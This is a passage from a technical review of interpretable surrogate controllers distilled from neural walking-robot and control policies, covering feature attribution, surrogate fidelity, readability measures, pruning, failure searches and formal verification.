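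Yu and colleagues measured importance with integrated gradients. A plain gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to an input at one point. Integrated gradients average the slope along a straight line from a baseline, here all zeros, to the current state, and multiply it by the distance the input has moved. For action $F_j$ and input $x_i$, the attribution is

$$\frac{x_i}{25} \sum_{k=1}^{25} \frac{\partial F_j\bigl(\tfrac{k}{25}\,x\bigr)}{\partial x_i} .$$

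Each input's score is the sum of its absolute attributions over all the actions. If a command is 0.9 times a position, the position's attribution is 0.9 times its current value, so an input that is currently zero scores zero even if the network would react strongly to a change in it. The method also needs a smooth function, so it can't be applied to a GBM. To compare the two models, an engineer has to shift or shuffle their inputs instead.

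| Inputs | Finding |
|---|---|
| Joint positions, body orientation, and the body's linear and angular velocity | About 80 per cent of total importance |
| Body position, joint velocity, joint torque, foot position and foot contact | About 20 per cent |

The ranking held on uneven ground with bumps of up to 3 centimetres and at gait frequencies of 1, 2 and 5 hertz. During each stride, joint positions and the body's linear velocity alternated as the most important inputs.

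The 80 per cent figure is partly a product of the calculation. Yu and colleagues subtract the overall average from every score and set any negative result to zero. If four inputs had constant scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the average would be 2.5 and the adjusted scores would be 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The top input's share would rise from 40 to 75 per cent, so the order of the inputs is more trustworthy than their percentages.

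They then trained new networks with only the important inputs. Averaged over five measures of performance, these reached 94.7 per cent of the original networks' level for getting up, 99.1 per cent for trotting and 93.7 per cent for bounding. Networks with only the five less important inputs reached 11.7 per cent of the original forward speed in trotting and 5.9 per cent in bounding. Their heading accuracy was 57.3 per cent of the original's, but a robot moving in random directions would score 0.5 out of 1 on that measure, so they were barely steering. In getting up, one such network did about as well as the others, but training succeeded much less often.

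These results are impressive for anyone choosing sensors, but the networks given only the important inputs also started their training episodes from hand-picked poses, while the original networks started from random ones. The hand-picked poses may have helped make up for the missing inputs.

Retraining is much weaker evidence of what the original networks responded to. Three joint angles determine where a leg's foot is relative to the body, so joint positions and foot positions carry almost the same information. Foot positions may rank low only because joint positions were also available. A network trained without joint positions could learn to use foot positions instead, so its success would not show that the original network ignored joint positions.

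*Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) reports a case in which the two kinds of test gave opposite results. Its policies imitate recorded movements, which two small networks called encoders compress into a few numbers. One encoder uses wavelets, which suit rhythmic signals, and the other has no prescribed structure. Quadruped policies trained with only the unstructured encoder worked better than those trained with only the wavelet encoder. But when the encoders' outputs were shuffled among 1,000 simulated robots, a quadruped policy trained with both turned out to rely mainly on the wavelet encoder, so comparing the separately trained policies would have given the wrong answer about which encoder mattered more to it.

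A policy trained without an input can adapt to its absence. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) uses this deliberately with groups of actions instead of sensors, holding each group at a neutral value throughout training so that the remaining actions can compensate. This shows what a controller can do without. A surrogate's explanation is a claim about a finished network, and removing something from that network after training shows what it depends on.

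The sensor inputs a robot needs also depend on the task. *Acrobotics* (2025) retrained a quadruped for an obstacle course with different parts of its body-sensor input set to zero. Leaving out any part appeared to change the results at the 90 per cent confidence level, though the effect of the sensor history was less clear. On flat or slightly bumpy ground, Yu and colleagues' robots could do without five of nine types of measurement.

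Yu and colleagues' study can't confirm that previous actions matter most, because their networks did not receive them. It does support Acero and Li's finding that the reward machine's state ranks high in the GBMs. Yu and colleagues' trotting and bounding networks had an extra input that marked the phase of the stride, and it accounted for 28 and 38 per cent of total importance, more than any of the nine types of measurement. The reward machine's state provides similar information, so it is probably important to the teachers as well. Yu and colleagues also suspect that foot contact ranked low because the phase already predicts when the feet touch the ground. Any input that overlaps with the reward machine's state could rank low for the same reason.

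### What recent studies check

Few studies of surrogate policies test whether surrogate and teacher respond to the same inputs. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted trees of about 1,800 splits to networks with 50 inputs and measured how often the two chose the same action on held-out data. The distance to the nearest target appeared in 18 per cent of the splits. Such counts describe the tree, although the paper presents them as an audit trail for the controller's behaviour. They are even cruder than feature importance, because a split that affects ten states counts as much as one that affects thousands.

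In a study by Qian and colleagues, participants answered four questions based on a decision tree and rated their trust in it. This helps show whether people can follow a tree, but they could follow it perfectly and trust it completely even if it were wrong about the network.

The choice of inputs can also give the surrogate an explanation that may not come from the network. Al-Tamari and Kadour designed the combined angle-and-velocity input of their pole-balancing tree to imitate a PD controller. This let the tree stay small, because one split on the combined input replaces many splits on the separate ones. The network may have discovered PD control, but the tree is poor evidence for this because the engineers supplied the idea.

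Work on language models suggests that the problem is real. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when a model whose internals are public can explain one whose internals are not. It found that a surrogate could predict the other model's outputs well and still differ from it in which parts of the input mattered. It recommends validating a surrogate at the level of the analysis one intends to perform. For a walking robot, someone who wants to know which sensors drive the hips should compare how the surrogate's and the network's commands change when the sensor readings change, not only the commands themselves. The result for language models may not carry over to robots, but the pushed joint shows that the same thing can happen there.

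In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found another limit of fidelity scores. He fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numbers and used their R² as a measure of how linear each network was. Some surrogates matched their network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over a simpler model. Several did worse than linear models trained directly on the data. A linear baseline would also help with the A1. If a weighted sum of the inputs already reproduced the network's commands with an R² of 0.95, a surrogate's score of 0.97 would mostly reflect the simple part of the policy, and its explanation might leave out whatever makes the network good at walking.

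### Must an inexact explanation be wrong?

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of this kind must be wrong. A surrogate that agreed completely with the original model could replace it, so since people keep the original, the surrogate must differ from it somewhere. A surrogate that agrees 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a reader who can't tell which cases are wrong has no basis for trusting any of its explanations.

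Rudin's other objection is that a surrogate can predict a model's output correctly while relying on different variables from the model. American courts use a proprietary program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate for the A1's network could likewise rely on the previous action where the network relies on the joint position, or vice versa.

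One answer is to require the surrogate to give the same output as the original for every possible input, a standard described in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). This would meet both objections. Two models that agree on every input also respond identically to every change of input, so they can't depend on different sensors, even if they calculate differently inside. Neither a GBM nor an EBM can meet this standard for a walking network, because both have a finite number of possible outputs, while the network's commands vary continuously. The survey also mentions requirements between a match everywhere and a match on a finite dataset. For a robot, an engineer could require that no command differ by more than 0.05 radians anywhere within a stated range of inputs, though proving this for a network with fifty inputs might be very hard.

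A better answer is that an inexact model can support true statements. Rudin's 90 per cent fits yes-or-no predictions, where each disagreement is an error. A boosted surrogate is slightly off almost everywhere, but an error of 0.02 radians doesn't make it false that the thigh command rises with commanded speed. This defends only individual statements that someone has checked, since a small average error doesn't guarantee that everything one might read off a surrogate is true.

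Robot engineers are also in a better position than the critics of COMPAS, who had no access to the program. They own the network and can run it beside the surrogate to check whether the two agree in any given state. They can also shift the inputs around that state to see whether the two agree for the same reasons. Rudin's worry that nobody knows which explanations to trust therefore has less force here, but only if the engineers run these tests. She is still right that they have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

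Rudin suggests that people who keep a black box instead of switching to a readable model should speak of "summary statistics" or "trends" rather than "explanations". Acero and Li's rankings fit that description. They show which inputs help predict a joint's command during ordinary walking. Nobody appears to have published the comparison of the network's and the surrogate's responses that would show whether both use those inputs in the same way.

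## Model size, readability and lost performance

A surrogate doesn't help an engineer who can't follow it, even if it responds to its inputs exactly as the network does. Testing directly whether people can read a surrogate is slow and expensive. Most researchers instead count its parts, such as the leaves of a tree, the weights of a linear model or the nodes of a formula, and compare the count with the performance that the surrogate loses.

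### Stand-ins for readability

Counting leaves or weights works reasonably well for comparing the readability of models of the same kind, but nobody knows how many leaves are as hard to read as one weight. A count can also reflect the software's settings more than the policy. Ringer and Tokic allowed their trees up to 1,024 leaves, and even the tree for balancing a pole on a cart grew far larger than it needed to be. They also point out that a large tree with understandable inputs may be more readable than a small tree without them. On a robot, a split on commanded speed is easier to understand than a split on the previous command to another leg's hip.

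Kohler and colleagues follow Lipton in separating the work of computing one action by hand from the work of reading the whole policy. They measure the first by the time a processor takes to compute an action, and the second by the size of the program in bytes. Both measurements apply to any kind of model. The two kinds of work differ most for trees, because a person computing one action follows a single branch and can ignore the rest. One model can take less work per action than another but be much larger. With the settings described earlier, an EBM surrogate for the A1 with 45 pairs per joint needs about a third as many steps per action as the GBM, but may hold almost 300 times as many numbers.

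Before measuring, they rewrite every policy as plain Python in which each multiplication and comparison is a separate step, which they call unfolding. Without unfolding, policies of the same kind scored almost the same whatever their size. One unfolded policy drives a car with a weak engine out of a valley:

$$\begin{aligned} y_0 &= 0.969\,x - 30.830\,v + 0.575 \\ y_1 &= -0.205\,x + 22.592\,v - 0.63 \\ y_2 &= -0.763\,x + 8.237\,v + 0.054 \end{aligned}$$

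Here $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its velocity. The car pushes left if $y_0$ is the largest, coasts if $y_1$ is, and pushes right if $y_2$ is. At the bottom of the valley, where $x$ is about −0.5, $y_0$ is the largest when $v$ is below about −0.009. Above that, $y_2$ is the largest until the car is close to its top speed. So the car pushes in the direction it is already rolling, which builds up momentum. The policy is short and anyone can compute its actions, but a reader needs some algebra to find the idea behind it.

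Processor time and program size don't measure this effort. A processor multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, but multiplying is harder for a person. Kohler and colleagues defend their measurements by showing that they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, which found decision trees easier to understand than models made of equations. By processor time, their trees were more readable than small networks. By program size, a small network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters, which fits Lipton's remark that a compact network may be easier to read than a very deep tree. These results give the measurements some support, but the study did not have people read the policies.

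### Forty thousand small policies

Kohler and colleagues compared imitation methods using roughly 40,000 surrogates of 15 types. One type was linear, five were ordinary decision trees of different sizes, and five were oblique trees, which can test combinations of inputs. The other four were networks with at most 16 units per layer. The 16 tasks were eight simple control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games.

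Small networks tended to earn the highest returns on the simple problems, and trees tended to do so on the Atari games. Kohler and colleagues found that the best compromise between return and readability was a network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for Pong, whichever of their two measures of readability they used. Only policies above a certain level of readability solved Pong. The researchers suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise, although trees may simply suit Pong.

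Although the surrogates fell short of their teachers on the robots on average, Kohler and colleagues report that fairly readable policies can solve HalfCheetah. But they count HalfCheetah as solved at a return of 3,000, and Ringer and Tokic's network for the same robot earned 8,898, so a surrogate could lose nearly two-thirds of that return and still pass. Kohler and colleagues also lowered some thresholds that they found too strict. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they used 2,000 instead of the usual 3,800.

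To find out which tasks allow readable policies, they trained a random forest to predict each policy's readability scores from properties of its task. The number of inputs was by far the best predictor of processor time, with 81 per cent of the total importance. It was also the best predictor of program size, but with only 36 per cent, while three measures based on the task's rewards had 14 to 17 per cent each. The number of inputs matters partly because a linear policy has one weight per input for every action.

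The result is hard to apply to the A1, which has about 50 inputs, because none of the 16 tasks has between 25 and 179. Every task with more inputs than that is an Atari game, so the forest can't separate the effect of having many inputs from the effect of being an Atari game.

### Rules with a linear formula in each

ORCAID, a method by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, is meant to keep trees small by splitting on weighted sums of inputs and using linear formulas in the leaves. It can represent a boundary that depends on, say, a joint's angle plus half its velocity with one split, while an ordinary tree needs many single-input splits to approximate it.

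The software judges a possible split by fitting a linear formula for every action to the states on each side and averaging the squared errors, weighting each side by its number of states. It draws many candidate splits through randomly chosen states, keeps the best one and improves it with an evolutionary search. In the leaves' formulas, it drops terms that hardly reduce the error.

It then looks for neighbouring regions that could share their formulas, and merges two regions if the error stays below a set limit or rises by less than 5 per cent in each. For a version of the valley car with continuous thrust, this left only two rules. One sets the thrust to $0.8x + 0.4$ and the other to $0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9$. Together they performed as well as the network.

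On a pendulum swing-up and balancing task, merging reduced a model from 130 numbers to 92 without lowering its return. When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues replaced the linear formulas in a model of depth 3 with constants, however, the return fell from 92 to 78 per cent of the network's.

They tested ORCAID on nine tasks with continuous actions, with three networks per task and three surrogates per network. Two of the tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah, involve legged robots. The competitors included Cubist, an older method whose rules test single inputs and end in a linear formula, and an ordinary decision tree. The table shows each method's highest average return as a share of the network's, with the model's size (roughly its number of weights and conditions) in brackets.

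| Task | ORCAID | Cubist | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley car | 98% (24) | 100% (62) | 99% (185) |
| Pendulum | 92% (59) | 95% (250) | 93% (1,600) |
| Pole on a cart | 92% (13) | 101% (4) | 92% (1,311) |
| Double pole on a cart | 103% (146) | 69% (1,600) | 5% (200) |
| Reaching arm | 82% (956) | 81% (4,800) | 56% (3,000) |
| Swimmer | 95% (460) | 101% (2,000) | 95% (2,400) |
| Spacecraft landing | 92% (625) | 90% (1,416) | 39% (2,700) |
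| Hopper | 90% (700) | 96% (3,200) | 18% (4,200) |
| HalfCheetah | 84% (3,215) | 86% (10,700) | 47% (4,600) |

Cubist's best models scored higher than ORCAID's on six of the nine tasks, although often by a small margin. These results are less favourable to ORCAID than Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' conclusion that it performs as well as the other methods or better. ORCAID's advantage is that its models are smaller. Cubist's were between two and eleven times as large on every task except the single pole on a cart, where one linear formula with four numbers matched the network.

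They also say that ORCAID's models are smaller than those of RuleFit, a third competitor, when the two perform similarly, but this is wrong for the Hopper robot. RuleFit uses one linear formula per action and adds yes-or-no terms to it. On Hopper, it earned 87 per cent of the network's return with 191 numbers, while ORCAID earned 83 per cent with about 300 and needed about 700 to reach 90 per cent.

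The size formula overstates the size of the decision trees. It counts every input of the task for each leaf, although a leaf only stores one number per action. A Hopper tree with two leaves contains one test and six output numbers, but the formula gives it a size of 24. A fairer count would make the trees look much more compact, but they would still have controlled both legged robots badly.

The copying errors on Hopper don't explain those failures. On test data, the decision tree had a mean squared error of 0.056, close to ORCAID's 0.051, yet it earned only 18 per cent of the network's return. RuleFit had a larger error, 0.079, but earned 87 per cent. The tree's commands jump from one constant to another, whereas RuleFit's mostly change smoothly, and a robot balancing on one leg may tolerate a smooth error better than a jump. Smooth commands don't guarantee a high return, since RuleFit earned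 only 7 per cent with the double pole.

### Reading ORCAID's rules

ORCAID's HalfCheetah model contains 3,215 numbers, which would take a person 54 minutes to read at one per second. A network with two hidden layers of 16 units, the largest that Kohler and colleagues tried, would have only 662 numbers for the same robot, yet few people would call it readable. The rules have the advantage of a visible structure, but that doesn't make them easy to interpret correctly.

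Lopez-Miguel and colleagues give an example from Swimmer, a chain of three links with two motors. Their smallest model has two regions, which they interpret as a power stroke and a recovery stroke. They say that the formulas for the recovery stroke show negative torques. The formula for the first motor is

$$0.3\,x_1 - 0.8\,x_2 + x_3 - 0.6\,x_4 + 0.4 ,$$

where $x_1$ is the rotation of the body, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the angles of the two motors, and $x_4$ is a velocity. The sign clearly depends on the state. ORCAID scales its inputs to lie between 0 and 1, and if the formula uses the scaled values, a state with every input at 0.5 belongs to the recovery stroke and has a torque of 0.35, which is positive. If the people who built the method can misread a formula with four inputs, an engineer with twelve joints and fifty inputs should check any interpretation by computing a few examples.

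Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models, rather than human readers, to rate the surrogates on 15 questions, with 5 as the best score. ORCAID scored much higher than the decision trees on most tasks, but on Hopper and HalfCheetah it averaged only 2.6, compared with 2.8 and 3.0 for the trees. The researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know whether people would agree with these ratings.

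### Pruning a tree

Another option is to fit a large tree and then prune it. Ringer and Tokic compare three pruning methods. One limits the tree's depth, and another removes splits whose training states nearly all have the same action. The third, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning, runs the policy on the task, counts how often the policy visits each node, and removes a batch of the least visited nodes. It then runs the pruned tree to measure its return.

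The return check is essential because a rarely visited node can be crucial, like a correction that a walking robot needs only when it is about to fall. The software accepts a cut if the new return is at least

$$R_{\min} = \min\bigl(\max(R_{\text{prev}} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\bigr) .$$

$R_{\text{prev}}$ is the return before the cut, $\Delta$ is the largest loss allowed in one step, and $\Phi$ is a floor for the whole process. $\Gamma$ is the original tree's return minus $\Delta$, and it prevents a lucky result from making later cuts impossible. If a batch fails, the software splits it in half and tries again until it finds the nodes the policy needs.

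This method did best on most tasks. For landing a spacecraft with continuous thrust, Ringer and Tokic report these steps, among others:

| Leaves | Average return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 | 90% |
| 654 | 219 | 83% |
| 126 | 164 | 62% |
| 121 | 137 | 52% |
| 32 | 206 | 78% |
| 31 | 168 | 64% |
| 29 | 185 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves is small enough to print on a page, and its return is above 200, the threshold for solving the task. It also beats the tree with 126 leaves, and removing one more leaf lowers the return by 38 points. Chance probably explains some of these differences, because the standard deviation of returns between episodes ranged from 91 to 164. Anyone who picks the best tree from such a list should test it again on new episodes, as Kohler and colleagues did with their best policies.

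Pruning is less useful for the legged robots. Even with all 1,024 leaves, the trees for Walker2d and HalfCheetah earned only about half of the network's return. After each cut, the software also merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which shrinks the tree without changing its behaviour. Joint commands are continuous, so two leaves will rarely match exactly, and merging them in a robot's tree would require a tolerance like ORCAID's. No one seems to have tried return-based pruning on the A1's boosted trees, though fast simulation should make it feasible.

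### How much complexity walking needs

Kohler and colleagues cite strong evidence that running does not require a complicated policy, despite the losses on HalfCheetah. In 2018, Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht showed that linear policies can solve the locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. In a linear policy, each motor's command is a weighted sum of the inputs, so HalfCheetah, with 17 inputs and six motors, can run with only 102 weights.

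They found these policies by changing the weights at random, running the robot, and moving the weights in the directions that increased the return, not by copying a network. Copying a network with a nearly linear model works much less well. On HalfCheetah, ORCAID's smallest model, which has two regions with linear formulas, reached 18 per cent of the network's return, and RuleFit with two rules reached 36 per cent. On Hopper, the two methods reached 72 and 77 per cent.

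A network can therefore use a more complicated function than its task requires. Searching directly for a simple controller may work better than distilling a network if the only goal is readability. But an explanation of an existing network has to account for its unnecessary complexity too.

The A1's task is harder than the MuJoCo tasks, where the robots only run forward on flat ground, because the A1 has to follow speed and turning commands in a prescribed gait. A linear policy could add a fixed amount to a thigh command in one half of the stride, but it couldn't make that amount grow with the commanded speed, because this requires multiplying two inputs. Still, even a linear policy for the A1, with only about 600 weights, would have been too long for Acero and Li's formula search, so the failure of their formulas is weak evidence that the A1 needs a complicated policy.

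### Tests with people

Qian and Zhao tested a surrogate on 30 people who had some training in reinforcement learning. They showed each participant situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree and asked which action the tree would choose. They recorded the answers and response times. After four trials, the participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

Qian and Zhao's test is too weak to support their conclusion that their approach substantially improves human understanding. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen image, and none of them has a known meaning. In one example, a reader checks that feature 12 is below 14,173, feature 4 is below 2,305 and feature 2 is below 6,695, and arrives at action 7. A participant could get every answer right by comparing numbers, without learning anything about how the policy plays.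 Qian and Zhao list the features' lack of known meaning as a limitation, along with their use of only one game and one surrogate. Without a second surrogate for comparison, the study also can't show that trees are easier to follow than other models.

ReShap, by Qian and colleagues, uses the same kind of test but fits its surrogates to all the states that the network visits, so the trees should describe the network better. Both papers also describe a task in which participants watch clips of the network and the surrogate playing and rate how much they trust each, which they can do without reading the surrogate. ReShap also has a language model explain the surrogates in plain words, which may help readers but gives them another explanation to check.

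None of these studies asked people to read a surrogate for a walking robot. The A1 would be a better subject than Ms. Pac-Man in one respect, because its inputs have names and physical meanings. An experimenter could show participants a state, raise one foot by two centimetres, and ask whether the network's hip command will increase or decrease. If people with the surrogate predicted this more accurately than people without it, that would be good evidence that the surrogate is readable and conveys something true about the network.

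## Running the readable model in place of the network

When the surrogate drives the robot, an explanation read from it is automatically true of the controller. But the engineer's tests of the network no longer apply. The surrogate needs its own, because it can fail in states that the network handles well.

Bastani and colleagues found such a failure in a simplified version of Pong. Their network played perfectly, and so did the 31-node tree they extracted from it with VIPER. When they tried to prove that the tree never loses, the software found a counterexample in which the ball starts close to a side wall and the paddle swings back and forth without catching it. The original network did not fail in this case.

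Random test runs easily miss cases like this. If none of $n$ random episodes ends in a fall, the true fall rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

Acero and Li tested their surrogates on 26 simulated copies of the A1. If each copy ran one episode without a fall, the result would still be compatible with a true fall rate as high as 11 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 episodes without a fall.

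### Changing the simulator

Cyranka and colleagues searched systematically for rare failures in distilled controllers. Besides the refitted formulas for the pendulum and the pole on a cart, they distilled each TD3-trained network into a smaller one with a single hidden layer. Then they changed how the simulator computes motion.

A simulator advances time in short steps of length $h$. The explicit Euler method updates the pendulum's angle using the old velocity, while the semi-implicit method updates the velocity first and uses the new value for the angle. Both approximate the same physics, so the choice should make little difference to a good controller. These are the average returns for the pendulum over 100 episodes, with $h = 0.05$ seconds:

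| Controller | Semi-implicit (used in training) | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Small network, 10 neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Formula, constants refitted with CMA-ES | −165 | −659 |
| Formula, constants refitted by gradient descent | −207 | −604 |
| Formula published by Mikel Landajuela and colleagues | −150 | −703 |

In the training simulator, three of the four simpler controllers are nearly as good as the deep network. With the explicit method, all four are much worse. Halving the time step $h$ with the semi-implicit method roughly doubled every return, to −298 for the deep network. This is probably because the same period then takes twice as many steps, so it doesn't show that the controllers got worse.

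The cart-pole controllers were trained with the explicit method. With that method, the deep network scored 383, the 25-neuron network 333 and the formula 334. With the semi-implicit method, the deep network still scored 381, but the 25-neuron network fell to 273 and the formula to 220.

### Searching for the worst starts

Cyranka and colleagues then used CMA-ES to search for the starting states with the highest total penalty. They wanted to find persistent solutions, which are trajectories that stay at least a set distance from the goal for the whole episode. In the pendulum's training simulator, the worst return they found over 1,000 steps was −426 for the deep network, −927 for the small network and −9,870 for a formula.

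The last number is $-1{,}000\,\pi^2$, the return for hanging straight down without moving. The formula refitted with CMA-ES shows how this can happen. It works out to

$$a = -2.09\,\omega\cos\theta - 8.39\,\sin\theta\cos\theta + 0.24\,\sin\theta ,$$

where $a$ is the torque, $\theta$ the angle from upright and $\omega$ the angular velocity. Below the horizontal, $\cos\theta$ is negative, so the $\omega$ term pushes in the direction of motion and builds up the swing. Above the horizontal, it brakes. When the pendulum hangs still, $\omega$ and $\sin\theta$ are both zero, so the torque is zero and the swing never begins. The formula refitted by gradient descent has the same fault. Landajuela's formula adds a constant torque of 0.27, and the worst return found for it was −874.

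An even shorter formula gets stuck in a different way:

$$a = -2.23\,\omega\cos\theta - 6.36\,\sin\theta .$$

The $\sin\theta$ term always pushes towards upright, but the motor's torque is limited to 2. At about 2.73 radians, or 0.41 radians from hanging, gravity cancels the maximum torque. Cyranka and colleagues prove that the pendulum fails to settle within 1,000 steps when it starts near this angle at low speed. An engineer could predict both failures from the formulas in a few minutes, but predicting them from a network's weights would be much harder.

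### Proving that a pendulum can spin forever

Other failures are much harder to see in a formula. Some of the controlled pendulums can spin forever. A simulation alone can't prove this, because rounding errors could create a false cycle or hide a slow drift away from one.

Cyranka and colleagues therefore use a computer-assisted proof. They collect the unknown states of a cycle in a vector $x$ and write the equations that link each state to the next as $G(x) = 0$. Newton's method gives an approximate solution $\bar x$. With $A$ as an approximate inverse of the matrix of derivatives $DG(\bar x)$, they consider the correction

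$$x \mapsto x - A\,G(x) .$$

If repeated corrections bring nearby points closer together, they must converge on an exact solution. The software computes three bounds:

- $Y$ bounds the size of the first correction, $\lVert A\,G(\bar x)\rVert$.
- $Z_0$ bounds the error of the approximate inverse, $\lVert I - A\,DG(\bar x)\rVert$.
- $Z_2$ bounds how much $A\,DG$ changes within a distance $r^*$ of $\bar x$.

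An exact cycle exists within $r^*$ if

$$Z_0 + Z_2 < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{Y}{1 - Z_0 - Z_2} \le r^* .$$

For example, if $Y$ is one billionth and $Z_0 + Z_2$ is 0.5, the exact cycle lies within about two billionths of the approximate one. The software uses interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a lower and an upper bound, so that rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof.

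The appendix lists 109 proven cycles for ten distilled pendulum formulas and ten more cycles for Landajuela's formula. The counts don't show how common the cycles are, since the tables list at most five for each formula and simulator setting. The search found no stable cycles for the deep network on the pendulum.

Ninety-five of the 109 cycles occur with the explicit method. This method tends to add energy to a swinging pendulum, so some of those cycles may result from simulation error. Only one of the ten formulas has proven cycles in the simulator used for training.

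The evidence from Landajuela's formula is more worrying. In the training simulator, the formula brought the pendulum to rest upright from all 100 starting angles tested. But Cyranka and colleagues prove that with steps of 0.001 seconds, the pendulum can spin forever under both simulation methods, taking 1.84 seconds per turn under one and 1.87 under the other. The two methods nearly agree at such small steps, so the cycle probably exists in the real physics and was missed because the training simulator was too coarse.

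### Carts that run away

For the cart-pole task, the penalty also counts the speeds of the cart and pole, and the search does not stop when the cart leaves the track. These are the highest penalties found over 2,000 steps, where −2,000 would be perfect:

| Controller | Explicit, $h = 0.01$ (training) | Semi-implicit, $h = 0.01$ | Explicit, $h = 0.005$ | Semi-implicit, $h = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
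| Formula | 29,878 | 41,447 | 8,694 | 11,204 |
| Small network | 521 | 2,684,697 | 2,344 | 798,442 |
| Deep network | −227 | −307 | 1,182 | 396,075 |

When the formula fails, the pole typically stays almost upright while the cart goes faster and faster. The regression kept only the pole's angle and angular velocity, so the formula can't respond to the cart's position or speed, as it must to keep the cart on the track.

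A formula's failures are easier to prove than a deep network's because the formula is simpler. The deep network has four proven cycles on this task, but they are harmless wobbles of at most about 0.06 radians. Cyranka and colleagues could not rigorously compute the penalties of its long trajectories, because the intervals widen at every step and the network's width makes this much worse.

They conclude that simpler controllers have more bad persistent solutions even when their average returns are similar. The pendulum results support this well. The cart-pole results support it less clearly, because with the semi-implicit method the small network had far worse trajectories than the formula, and the deep network also failed badly when $h$ was halved.

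The study also can't show whether the problem comes from the controllers' simplicity or from distillation. The deep network learned the task by reinforcement learning, while all the distilled controllers began as copies of it. Training a 10-neuron network directly with TD3 would have shown whether small size alone causes the problem.

It isn't clear how far these findings apply to walking robots. The pendulum has two state variables and the cart-pole has four, and there was only one deep network for each. Boosted surrogates for the A1 are also far larger than these formulas. But the search needs only a simulator, so an engineer could use CMA-ES to search for the combinations of starting posture, velocity and push that make the A1's surrogate walk worst. Repeating the tests with a smaller simulation step would take even less effort.

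### What software can prove about trees

A proof can cover infinitely many states at once. The counterexample in simplified Pong came from an attempt to prove that the controller never loses. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces and the tree has a fixed action in each region, so every time step follows a linear rule within each region. Bastani and colleagues wrote these rules as logical conditions and had a solver check whether any permitted start leads to a loss. They then tried two repairs separately, adding one test at the top of the tree and lengthening the paddle by one unit. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. Adding such a test by hand is much easier in a tree than in a network.

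For the Atari version of Pong, they had no model of the game's physics, so they proved only how far the inputs can change from a given state before the tree's action changes. This took under 2.9 seconds per state for the 769-node tree. For a network that played the same game, the verification tool Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

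The proofs about balancing a pole are more limited. Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree with a single test keeps the pole up while the cart moves, but the proof covers only ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system returns to its target from every nearby state. Neither the tree nor the network it was distilled from was stable, although both earned a perfect reward, so they distilled a classical controller instead of a neural network and gave the tree linear formulas in its leaves.

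To prove stability, the software searched for a Lyapunov function $V(s)$, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and which decreases as the system moves. It found one in 3.9 seconds. The function guarantees that the system returns to the target from any state in which each variable is within 0.03 of its target value, but only for a polynomial approximation of the physics.

An ordinary boosted model could not pass this test on the pole because its output is constant in a small region around the target, so it doesn't respond to a slight lean. On the A1, the PD controller still reacts to small joint movements, so the robot may be stable when standing. A proof of stability would have to include the PD controller.

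### Why a walking robot is harder

Each of the A1's four feet can be on the ground or in the air, which gives 16 combinations with different equations of motion. Over ten simulation steps there are $16^{10}$, or about a trillion, possible sequences, without counting slips. Most can't occur, but the solver has to rule them out. Foot contact also complicates the proof method for cycles, which requires smooth equations around every state in the cycle, because the equations change abruptly when a foot lands.

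The surrogate adds its own complexity. A single tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves. A GBM computes the command for one joint by adding a leaf value from each of 100 trees, which allows up to $8^{100}$ combinations of leaves, although many are impossible because their conditions contradict each other. Bastani and colleagues' tree for the running robot HalfCheetah earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for its network, but they report no proof about the tree.

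Facts about the commands alone are much easier to prove. For an EBM, the engineer adds the constant and the largest entry in every table. If the sum is below a joint's limit, no sensor reading can produce a command above that limit. Adding the largest leaf of each tree gives the same kind of guarantee for a GBM. To bound the error that a faulty foot-height sensor can cause in the hip command, the engineer can add up the differences between the largest and smallest entries in each table that uses foot height. These proofs answer some of a certifier's questions, but they don't show that the robot stays upright.

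### Training the formula on reward

A readable model that will control the robot itself may not need to be trained to imitate a neural network. In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) compared two ways to find a formula for the policy. Their own method, GPRL, uses a genetic search that scores each formula by its return in a learned model of the system. The alternative is ordinary symbolic regression, which fits formulas to the actions of a neural network trained in the same learned model. They ran each search ten times per task and tested the resulting formulas on the actual system, which was also a simulation.

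| Task | Formulas evolved on reward | Formulas fitted to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | Slightly better on average | Nearly as good |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Better, with similar results in every run | Worse, with large differences between runs |
| Controlling a simulated industrial plant | Better than the network from a complexity of 11 | Performance broke down |

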